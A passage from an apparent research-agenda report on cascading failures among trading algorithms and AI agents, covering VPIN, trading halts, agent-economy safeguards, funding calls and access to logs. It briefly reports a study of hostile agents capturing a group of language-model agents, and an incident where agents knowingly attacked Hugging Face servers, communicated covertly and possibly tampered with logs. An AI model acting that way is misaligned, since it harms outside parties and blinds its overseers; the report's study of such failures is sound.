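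The inventors rejected the criticism. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A Comment* (2012), they accused Andersen and Bondarenko of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate", and in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A rejoinder* (2014) they said that independent research had refuted the critics. By then they had adopted a different way of separating buying from selling. But Andersen and Bondarenko had tested that version too and found the pre-crash level even less unusual, as VPIN had been higher on 49 earlier days. In *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* (2015), they used more detailed data to classify trades accurately. They concluded that VPIN predicted volatility only because volatility caused errors in VPIN's own classification of trades.

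The critics have the stronger case, mainly because they asked whether VPIN adds anything to figures that traders already have, such as trading volume. Any proposed signal for AI agents should face the same comparison, for example with a plain count of messages. The data contain only one crash, so neither side can say how often VPIN detects them. An alarm that sounds once a month might still be worth having if it only prompts an official to look more closely, but it would be a poor reason to stop trading.

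### Forecasting a group's behaviour from ordinary logs

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, August 2026) used records of normal operation to forecast how a group of AI agents would respond to hostile members it had not yet encountered, rather than waiting for a warning sign.

Twelve copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, played security staff deciding whether to escalate or dismiss an alert. The program repeatedly paired these agents at random, and their instructions rewarded them for matching their partner's choice. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. After fifteen rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with "committed" ones that always dismissed the alert. The main alert was deliberately borderline, so dismissing it was not clearly wrong.

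From the rounds without committed agents, Magistrali and Shani measured how likely an agent was to dismiss the alert when zero, one, two, three, four or five of its last five partners had done so. To use these six numbers as a forecast, they supposed that honest agents dismiss the alert with average probability m. If k of N agents always dismiss it, the share of dismissals that an agent sees is about

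((N − k)m + k) / N

With four committed agents out of twelve and m at 0.65, that share is 77%. The six measured numbers then give the average response to a 77% share. The forecast is the value of m at which that average response equals m, so that the group's behaviour reproduces itself.

The researchers recorded their forecasts before running the tests. Each measured figure is an average over four runs.

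| Committed agents out of twelve | Forecast probability of dismissal | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

The forecasts had an average error of 0.0058, and the researchers had promised only to come within 0.05. They point out that a constant guess of 0.65 would also have passed, but its average error would have been about five times as large, and nobody could have known in advance to guess 0.65. The forecasts weren't completely blind, because results with other numbers of committed agents had influenced the choice of model.

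The same method stayed within 0.05 for groups of 24 and 48, though it tended to predict too many dismissals. The borderline alert required data from the whole group. A forecast that Magistrali and Shani based on one agent, tested alone with invented histories, overstated the group's normal rate of dismissal by 0.18.

A good forecast of the average dismissal rate doesn't show when a group will go badly wrong. The study defines "capture" as three rounds in a row in which at least 75% of the honest agents dismiss the alert, and it doesn't forecast when this will happen. Suppose there are seven honest agents who decide independently, so at least six must dismiss the alert to reach 75%. If each dismisses it with probability 0.60, the chance of capture in any given three rounds is 0.4%. At 0.685 the chance is 2.7%, nearly seven times higher, although the average dismissal rate has risen by only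 8.5 percentage points. Real agents copy one another, which probably makes long runs of dismissal more common than this calculation suggests.

An operator who watches only the average after intervening can also wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. In four runs, the researchers removed the committed agents after capture had occurred. The average returned to the range they had forecast, and each group left the captured state, but all four later fell back into it for a time.

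Letting honest agents read one another's reasons had mixed results as a possible safeguard. Committed agents changed the group's behaviour less when honest agents could read real reasons than when they saw random words of the same length. But agents that could read reasons dismissed the alert more often even without any committed agents, so the group started closer to capture and reached it 39 rounds earlier on average. This comparison used only six pairs of runs.

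All these results come from one small model on one type of task, with an instruction to agree. Three other model families hardly varied their answers on these alerts, so the researchers could not test the forecast on those models. An operator of a real network would also need a log of what each agent had seen.

### When halts interfere with one another

After the Flash Crash, American exchanges adopted a rule called limit-up/limit-down. If the price of a share or fund moves too far from its recent average and stays there, trading in it stops for five minutes. The rule faced its first severe test on 24 August 2015.

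Markets were already falling on fears about China. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down more than 5% before the market opened at 9:30, and the E-mini had reached its 5% limit. During the day, the rule stopped trading 1,278 times. Of those halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange, according to InvestmentNews's *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

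An exchange-traded fund depends on dealers to keep its price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund becomes too cheap, dealers buy it and sell the shares. Suppose a fund holds one share each of two companies, both worth $50 on Friday. On Monday one opens at $47, the other has not opened, and the fund is trading at $90. If the second share also opens at $47, the fund is worth $94, but if it opens at $40, the fund is worth only $87. A careful dealer waits for the second share to open, and without dealers the fund's price can fall far enough to trigger its own trading halt.

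Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, report that almost half the shares on the New York Stock Exchange had not opened by 9:40, which hindered the dealers. They also found that 773 of the halts followed a rise in price and 505 followed a fall, so the safeguard probably interrupted many recoveries. They work for BlackRock, which sells exchange-traded funds and had an interest in blaming the exchanges. Unopened shares can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq share opened on time. Four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no halt.

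Each halt worked as intended for its own security, but together the halts and late openings removed the prices that dealers needed. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that differences in when and how exchanges responded made the problems worse. An engineer using hazard analysis might have found this danger by asking what happens when a halt in one share removes information that others rely on.

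### Rushing to sell before the doors close

China introduced a trading halt for its whole stock market at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5%, trading stopped for fifteen minutes, and if it moved more than 7%, the market closed for the day (BOFIT, 2016).

On Monday 4 January the index fell 5%, and brokers received a flood of sell orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On Thursday the fall went from 5% to 7% within one minute of trading resuming, DW reported, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), its spokesman said that the rule was not the main reason for the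 slump but had done more harm than good.

The pause was meant to give investors time to think, but many of them used it to decide to sell. A trader who needs cash by the evening might prefer to wait for prices to recover. But if the index has already fallen 6% and the market closes at 7%, waiting could leave her unable to sell. So she sells now, which pushes the index closer to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, whereas the first two American ones, at 7% and 13%, are six points apart.

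*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect in a mathematical model of investors who know that a halt is possible. As the market nears the threshold, prices become much more volatile and trading surges. The rule therefore raises the chance that prices reach the level that triggers it, as an earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) states. The 2024 version also reports that market data support the model's predictions.

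One safeguard can strengthen the magnet effect of another. Chinese exchanges also limit how far each share's price can move in a day. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their upper limit during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of that limit became six times stronger when the index was within 3% of triggering the market-wide halt.

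It's harder to show how much of the fall in January 2016 was due to the rule. Prices are volatile in any crash, whether or not a halt is near, and the rule was in force for only four trading days. Chinese shares had fallen more than 7% on several days in the summer of 2015, when no such rule existed. A convincing study would compare similar falls with and without a halt, minute by minute. Still, the one-minute rush on 7 January is hard to explain unless traders were trying to sell before the rule closed the market.

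*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering trading halts by volatility instead of price, so that there is no fixed price at which traders expect a halt. In the paper's model, this weakens the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before an expected halt. Programs that could estimate the volatility trigger might still race to sell before it is reached, and a testbed could examine whether they do.

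### Limiting what agent markets can do outside

An operator who can't stop a failure quickly may still be able to contain it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They use "permeability" to mean how much such a market and the human economy affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else, and they warn that a flash crash among agents could then spread to the human economy.

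A fully sealed market would be useless, they say, because its value comes from doing things for people. One compromise is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose the exchange pays out at most $1 million an hour, and it takes three hours to detect a failure and stop payments. Then at most $3 million can leave through the exchange, whatever the agents do. In general,

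largest loss through a gate = maximum flow × time to detect and stop

so an operator with slow detection can compensate with a smaller gate. But the limit could create a magnet effect of its own. If agents expect the exchange to close, each has reason to withdraw money first, as in a run on a bank. The limit also does nothing about losses that spread without a payment, such as when outside firms copy the prices they see in the agents' market.

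*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues, describes safeguards in more detail. It addresses the risk that many limited agents could together acquire the general abilities of a person, even if nobody has built a single system that has them. It proposes that agents reach outside data only through approved channels, and that people check important actions before they take effect.

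Human checking soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. A person who checks one action a minute can check 480 in an eight-hour day. If a million agents in a market each take ten important actions a day, checking them all would take over 20,000 people. Human checks therefore suit only rare and serious actions.

For faster failures, *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes halts in stages. A sudden rise in transactions might first trigger higher fees or slower service for the busiest agents, and only in the worst case a pause of all non-essential activity. Staged halts suit uncertain alarms better than a single drastic halt, because a false alarm at the first stage does little harm. The proposal also requires a way to stop tasks that an agent has passed on to others, and a procedure for restarting safely.

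Capable agents are expected to stay just below any fixed threshold, so one proposal is to use triggers that change and that participants can't see. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, because agents would have no known level to race towards. But agents might withdraw at the first sign of trouble if a halt could come at any moment. Nobody appears to have compared hidden and published triggers in a market of AI agents.

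The authors say that many of their measures have yet to be fully developed in practice. The Hugging Face incident, which came later, is a reason for doubt about insulation in particular, because the agents found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not intended. A serious trial would need to establish at least the following:

- how much of a crash started deliberately inside a test market reaches a simulated outside economy, with gates of different sizes and with none;
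- whether agents under pressure find routes around the gates;
- how often each stage of the halt responds to a false alarm, and what that costs users;
- whether activity surges as a trigger approaches, for both published and hidden triggers;
- what happens in the first minutes after the market reopens.

Even a successful trial would not show who would use such a market. Tomašev and colleagues point out that permeability depends on many people's choices and that no one person controls it. If one market makes agents wait at a gate and another doesn't, firms in a hurry will choose the second. Researchers could measure how large a discount or delay it takes to change that choice, which would show how much an insulated market would have to offer to attract the business it is meant to make safe.

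## Organising and funding the programme

Trials like these need people from several professions, private companies' logs, and money. A firm has little reason to pay for research that would help its rivals as much as itself, so most of the money has to come from governments, charities or groups of companies. Researchers have drawn up programmes for such funders since at least 2006.

### Six earlier agendas

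In 2006, the year of Jeffrey Mogul's agenda, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University published *Ultra-Large-Scale Systems*, a study for the US Army of how to build software with billions of lines of code. The SEI team argued that nobody would control such a system as a whole, and that some of its parts would always be changing or failing. They compared designing one to planning a city.

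Ian Sommerville, Dave Cliff and colleagues began *Large-scale complex IT systems* (2012) with the Flash Crash. They argued that software engineers usually assume a system has one owner and clear boundaries, and that neither is true of a "coalition" of systems whose owners may be rivals. They listed ten research questions, including how to certify a coalition and how to recognise warning signs of trouble in it.

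FuturICT, a far more ambitious project led from ETH Zurich and University College London, was meant to build a "Living Earth Simulator" that would model society using data from around the world. It reached the final of a European Union competition for projects of up to €1 billion over ten years, but in January 2013 the EU chose research on graphene and on the human brain instead.

According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Complexity, Risk and Resilience*, researchers at Oxford explored the narrower question of how and when a model from one field, such as ecology, can be used in another, such as finance. Their projects covered financial crises, Britain's critical infrastructure and online social behaviour.

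In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying algorithms the way biologists study animals. Researchers would study single machines, groups of machines, and machines mixed with people, and ask how their behaviour works, how it developed, what purpose it serves and how it evolved.

The most practical of the six was a British programme on the safety of infrastructure, described in Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems strategy*. The University of York drew up a framework that traces the causes of complexity through to system-wide failures and separates controls in the design from controls during operation. Engineering X then tested it with 131 workshop participants from 20 countries. Most found it useful, but people from different industries meant different things by "safety", "resilience" and "robustness", and no group could define an acceptable level of risk.

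| Agenda | Money | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| SEI report | A study paid for by the US Army | A name for the problem and seven research areas |
| Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues | Part of a British programme of about £14 million | Ten questions and a group of trained engineers |
| FuturICT | About €1.5 million to prepare the bid | A detailed plan and some smaller projects |
| Oxford Martin programme, 2012–2019 | Several grants, including EU funding | Research on moving models between fields, much of it in economics |
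| *Machine behaviour* | None of its own | A name for the field; Rahwan directs a related research centre in Berlin |
| Engineering X | £5 million over five years from 2019 | The York framework and 19 commissioned case studies |

The lists of questions closely resemble one another. Mogul wanted methods of prediction and diagnosis in 2006, Sommerville's group wanted them in 2012, and funders were asking for them again in 2026. Progress has been slow partly because the problem is hard, but also because none of these agendas appears to have produced a lasting collection of logs from failures between algorithms, so each new group started almost from nothing. Engineering X did pay for case studies, but their titles concern railways, floods, a ferry disaster, nursing homes and similar subjects, and none mentions programs that trade or negotiate with one another.

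One of the most reusable products was the Bristol Stock Exchange, a small, free piece of software that Cliff released in 2012. It simulates an exchange on which students and researchers can test trading programs. Anyone could run it, and it cost very little compared with a Living Earth Simulator.

### The $10 million call of June 2026

The newest agenda comes with funding for outside researchers. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes an offer of up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents behave as a group. The funders are Google DeepMind; Google.org, Google's charitable arm; Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy; the Cooperative AI Foundation; and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). They took *Distributional AGI Safety* as one of their starting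 points.

The full agenda, in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has four clusters:

1. **Sandboxes and testbeds.** Realistic environments in which agents with different principals interact over long periods.
2. **The science of agent networks.** How a group's abilities and failures depend on its size, its mix of agents and their connections, and whether a group can pursue "goals" that none of its members has.
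3. **Agent infrastructure.** Stress tests of the systems through which agents identify themselves, build reputations and make binding commitments.
4. **Oversight and control.** Ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to particular agents and steady a volatile network.

The clusters are in a deliberate order, because the funders expect work in the later ones to build on the earlier ones. They emphasise testbeds most, because researchers cannot compare results without them. A testbed should be large enough, use agents that behave like the most capable ones, be safe for studying dangerous behaviour, and give reproducible results. Its builders should also be able to state when its findings apply outside it.

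It is hard to make a study both large and realistic, because thousands of the best agents are expensive to run. The funders suggest training smaller, cheaper models to imitate them. These substitutes would need to be tested in groups as well as alone, because group behaviour varied greatly between models in Ashery and colleagues' experiments. A small model could copy a large one's individual answers quite well and still poorly predict how the large one behaves in a crowd.

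The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the terms. Grants could be up to $300,000 for exploratory work or $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects, and could last one or two years. The whole fund would cover ten of the largest grants or 33 of the largest exploratory ones. Universities and non-profit organisations in any country could apply. Companies could take part but not lead, and independent researchers needed a non-profit to manage the money. Applicants also had to explain why commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem, and they could not use the money for lobbying.

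Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders promised decisions in the autumn. They do not appear to have announced any awards by 7 October.

The timetable doesn't fit the intended order of work well, because all four clusters opened in the same round. A team that starts building a testbed in late 2026 may finish it in 2028, just as the teams that were supposed to use it run out of money. The funders partly address this by encouraging testbed builders to work with applicants in other clusters. Awarding the testbed grants a year before the others would have addressed it better, but would have delayed the other work.

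No cluster is devoted to records of past failures, either. The nearest items are tools for tracking incidents among agents and methods for using data from real deployments to design testbeds. A reporting scheme like aviation's would also be hard to run on these grants. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences funds long projects one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress. That is sensible for an experiment, but a firm may hesitate to report its near misses to an office that could close the next year.

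### ARIA's bet on secure agreements

One of the five funders, ARIA, is spending several times as much on its own programme, *Scaling Trust*. This British government programme of nearly £50 million aims to help AI agents coordinate securely. It funds open-source tools, theory and an Arena, a physical site in the UK due to open in early 2027. Agents there will run businesses in a small economy, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will compete to run a successful business and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses, with a prize fund of several million pounds.

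ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams working on tools and describes two working on theory. One Cambridge team is hiding identifying marks in robots' movements. A theory team is studying models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for three to eighteen months.

*Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis for ARIA's programme, describes the aim as letting agents make contracts with one another quickly, cheaply and without an intermediary. In one example, a delivery vehicle's agent pays the agents of people living on a street for the pollution it will cause there. Software could negotiate over sums as small as two pence, which no human would do. ARIA will judge the programme by whether its tools work without expert help, withstand attacks in competitions, come with mathematical guarantees and are used in industry.

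Secure contracts would prevent fraud, but a network can fail even when every party honours its contracts. If profnath and bordeebook had verified each other's identity and signed every price, the product of their multipliers would still have been 1.268. Easier negotiation can make matters worse by shortening each cycle. If a thousand delivery agents see that one street has become cheap and all book it within a second, the street will be blocked even though every payment is valid.

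The Arena could still be very useful for studying this. ARIA says the Arena's designers intend to score agents on how well they do their tasks and how secure they are. They could add a score for the economy as a whole, based on measures such as how far prices swing or how many businesses fail together. The organisers can also keep complete logs from the first day, which nobody has for a real market.

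### An order of work

An order of work follows from what each kind of study needs before it can begin.

| Stage | Needs first | Output | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and maps | Access to logs | Reconstructed failures, near misses and ordinary days, with the links between programs | A second team with the same logs finds the same sequence of events, and the map shows in advance which programs a shared outage will stop |
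| Calibrated models | Records and maps | Simulations whose rules come from logs | They correctly forecast days kept out of the calibration, including days without a failure |
| Shared testbeds | Some records to check against | An environment that several laboratories can run | Two laboratories get the same result, and a recorded failure recurs under its original conditions but not under conditions that were harmless in reality |
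| Rival predictions | Models and testbeds | Published forecasts from explanations that disagree | New data rule out at least one explanation |
| Safeguards | An explanation that has survived | A limit, halt or rule, with its expected benefit and cost | It reduces harm even when participants try to get round it, and then does so in a staged trial |

The programme should test rival predictions before it develops safeguards, because a regulator who acts on the wrong explanation pays for a safeguard that does nothing. If the large seller caused the Flash Crash, an exchange should slow down large sellers. If Sarao's fake orders caused it, the exchange should police cancelled orders. If broken links between venues caused it, the exchange should try to keep those links open.

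A handful of records may be enough to choose between two theories if the theories make very different predictions. Suppose one theory implies that 90% of small crashes involve a large seller, and another implies 30%. If researchers obtain account-level records of five crashes and find a large seller in all of them, that result is 243 times as likely under the first theory, since (0.9 ÷ 0.3)⁵ = 243. If the theories had predicted 60% and 50%, the same result would be only about 2.5 times as likely under the first. Researchers should therefore look for the question on which two theories disagree most before they request data.

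The stages can overlap. One laboratory can start on a testbed while others collect records, and a surprising result from the testbed may show that the records need an extra field. Some safeguards, such as caps on daily price changes and staged releases, needn't wait for a theory. The order matters most for safeguards that could backfire, such as market-wide halts, because their effect depends on how participants respond.

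The 2026 call funds testbeds, models and safeguards. Nobody has yet offered comparable funding for the records, and obtaining them would take more than money.

### Who holds the logs

The developer of an AI agent may have its transcripts, the firm that deployed it has its instructions, and the platform where it interacted with other agents has their messages. An investigator needs all three sets of records. In finance, exchanges hold the orders, but trading firms keep the rules behind their programs. METR and Redwood had access to OpenAI only because the company allowed it.

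The US Office of Financial Research shows what legal powers can add. The Dodd-Frank Act set it up in 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, to collect data on threats to the whole financial system. It can require reports from financial companies and, if necessary, issue a subpoena. Large banks fund it through a compulsory charge, so they cannot withdraw their support if they dislike a finding. Even with its legal powers, the office did not adopt its first rule for a regular data collection, on a market for very short-term loans, until 2019.

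The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft and other transport accidents. It can inspect wreckage and compel companies to hand over documents, but it cannot fine anyone. The law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to stay silent. Manufacturers take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best, but the board's own staff are in charge.

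A body for networks of algorithms would need both the Office of Financial Research's continuous data collection and the safety board's power to demand evidence after an event, including from companies that did nothing wrong. Continuous collection is necessary for knowing what an ordinary day looks like. The power to demand evidence is essential when a failure arises from the interaction of parts that each work properly, because the log needed to explain it may belong to a firm nobody suspects.

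Air crash investigators also rely on flight recorders, which airliners must carry and which are built to survive a crash. The equivalent for AI agents would be a log that the agents cannot alter. METR could not rule out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tampered with their message board, and such a log would have shown whether they had.

Europe has gone furthest in opening companies' data to outside researchers. Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks. But the law was written for risks such as illegal content and harm to elections, so researchers would find it hard to use for studying a price spiral between two booksellers.

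Some of the new tools for agents could make investigation harder. One of the contracts in ARIA's thesis is "verifiable forgetting", in which a lender's agent proves that it has deleted a customer's financial history. This would benefit customers, but it might also remove records that are essential to a later investigation. The thesis also lists concealed messages among agents' new abilities, while the joint call, which ARIA helps to fund, includes research on ways to detect them. Both aims can be reasonable, since people want privacy from strangers and investigators want to find collusion. The tools will have to allow for both from the start, perhaps by storing encrypted logs that can be opened only with a court's permission.

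### When developers pay

Google and its charitable arm are two of the five funders of the joint call. Google sells AI agents and created A2A, a widely promoted protocol through which agents communicate. Schmidt Sciences cites A2A as an example of infrastructure that tends to put usefulness ahead of security. But the call asks researchers to strengthen existing protocols and discourages attempts to replace them, on the grounds that replacing such entrenched protocols is less likely to succeed. That may well be right, but it also suits Google, whose own protocol is becoming entrenched. A panel without Google might have left the question open.

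Medicine has the best evidence on whether such interests matter. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results about 1.27 times as often as other studies. The sponsored studies were not noticeably worse on the usual quality checks, so the bias seems to enter elsewhere, for example in the choice of what to compare a drug with. The equivalent for agent networks would be funding studies of attacks by outsiders while neglecting studies of what happens when a developer's own agents work as intended.

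One protection is to give the company no say in which projects its money funds. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, and said its money would not influence the existing selection process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In the joint call, by contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that whichever party funds a project may add its own limitations, which the final award would have to record. Publishing those limitations would let readers judge whether they mattered.

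The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a stronger model. American car makers and the federal environment agency have shared its costs since 1980, and neither controls its research. In the 1990s industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and complained that they couldn't see its data, which included confidential medical information. The institute's analysts got access, repeated the work, and in 2000 largely confirmed the result. A similar institute could examine AI developers' logs on behalf of people who can't be given access to them.

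ARIA's use of public money also raises questions. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA gave £6 million to a company backed by Eric Schmidt, among other awards to American businesses. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams in the UK. None of this directly concerns Scaling Trust, but it shows how closely connected the field is. For instance, the Institute for Decentralized AI is among ARIA's teams and is also one of 11 recipients of a separate $5 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

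The funders behind the joint call are offering money but have not promised to share logs from their own agents. Google could make the research more independent by sharing its logs than by giving another million dollars, provided that someone outside the company chose which logs to share.

### One discipline or several?

One argument for a single discipline is that ideas often move between fields. May's stability condition began in ecology and Hawkes processes became a tool of earthquake research, and both are now applied to financial markets. Confidential reporting could spread from aviation in the same way. Failures also cross industries. Engineering X cites British floods in 2015, when a loss of power disrupted communications, banking, food supply and health care. A specialist in any one of those areas would have seen only part of the failure.

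The case for separate disciplines is that the details of each system matter. May's and Watts's models differ on whether extra links are dangerous, and researchers have to know the particular system to tell which model applies. Data and legal powers are also divided by industry, so anyone who wants trading records has to deal with a financial regulator and learn its rules. A general framework can easily become just a list of sensible questions. Participants in Engineering X's workshop praised the York framework for prompting such questions, but asked for more detail at every level.

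It seems better to have a small common core and do most of the work within each industry. The core would include a shared format for records, the statistics of rare and dependent events, and rules for reporting experiments. These are easy to share and much less useful if every field invents its own. The models would be left to people who know how an exchange matches orders or how a grid responds when a line fails.

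Researchers can test whether the core should grow. They could calibrate a model of cascades on one kind of network, use it to forecast failures in another, and compare its forecasts with those from the simplest method that specialists there already use. If borrowed models regularly forecast better, a general science is possible. The Oxford programme asked when models can be moved between fields, and a public list of such attempts, including the unsuccessful ones, would begin to answer that question.

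### Should the money go to single systems instead?

A sceptic could accept all this and still think the money would be better spent on making each system safe. An agent that won't break into other companies' servers is safer in every network it joins, including ones nobody has mapped. The worst incident so far supports this view, since each agent that attacked Hugging Face knew it was going outside its task. Better coordination would not have helped, because the agents already coordinated very well, and tools for making trustworthy promises to one another might have made them more effective.

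That is a difficulty for ARIA, whose thesis is that coordination can be separated from alignment (making agents faithful to what people want), so that progress is possible "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". A contract protects the parties to it, but not an outsider whom two misaligned agents have agreed to rob. ARIA would presumably answer that industry is already working on alignment, and that agents will be dealing with one another long before anyone has solved it.

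The sums partly support that answer. The Alignment Project has over £27 million (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system to monitor other AI systems, has received C$300 million from Canada and Germany, roughly twenty times the joint call (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Earlier British grants for protecting infrastructure and other social systems from AI risks totalled at most £4 million, with 20 grants of up to £200,000 (AI Security Institute, *Strengthening AI resilience*). Scaling Trust is larger than the Alignment Project, but most of its money pays for building tools, not for studying how networks fail.

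A neglected subject isn't necessarily a good investment, though. Suppose, to invent some figures, that faults in single systems cause 80% of the expected harm and interactions between sound systems cause 20%. If spending $10 million on faults would reduce the harm they cause by 1%, spending it on interactions would be better only if it reduced the harm from interactions by more than 4%. That fourfold difference is plausible, because another $10 million may change little in a field that already has hundreds of millions. If interactions caused only 2% of the harm, the percentage reduction would have to be more than 49 times as large.

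Nobody knows what share of incidents could not have been prevented by repairing a single component, but the records would help to estimate it. If investigators found 20 such incidents in a random sample of 100, the true share would probably lie between about 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to guide a budget. Public databases depend on press coverage, so they could not supply a random sample. Investigators would also have to record how much harm each incident did, since one market collapse could do more harm than the other 99 incidents combined.
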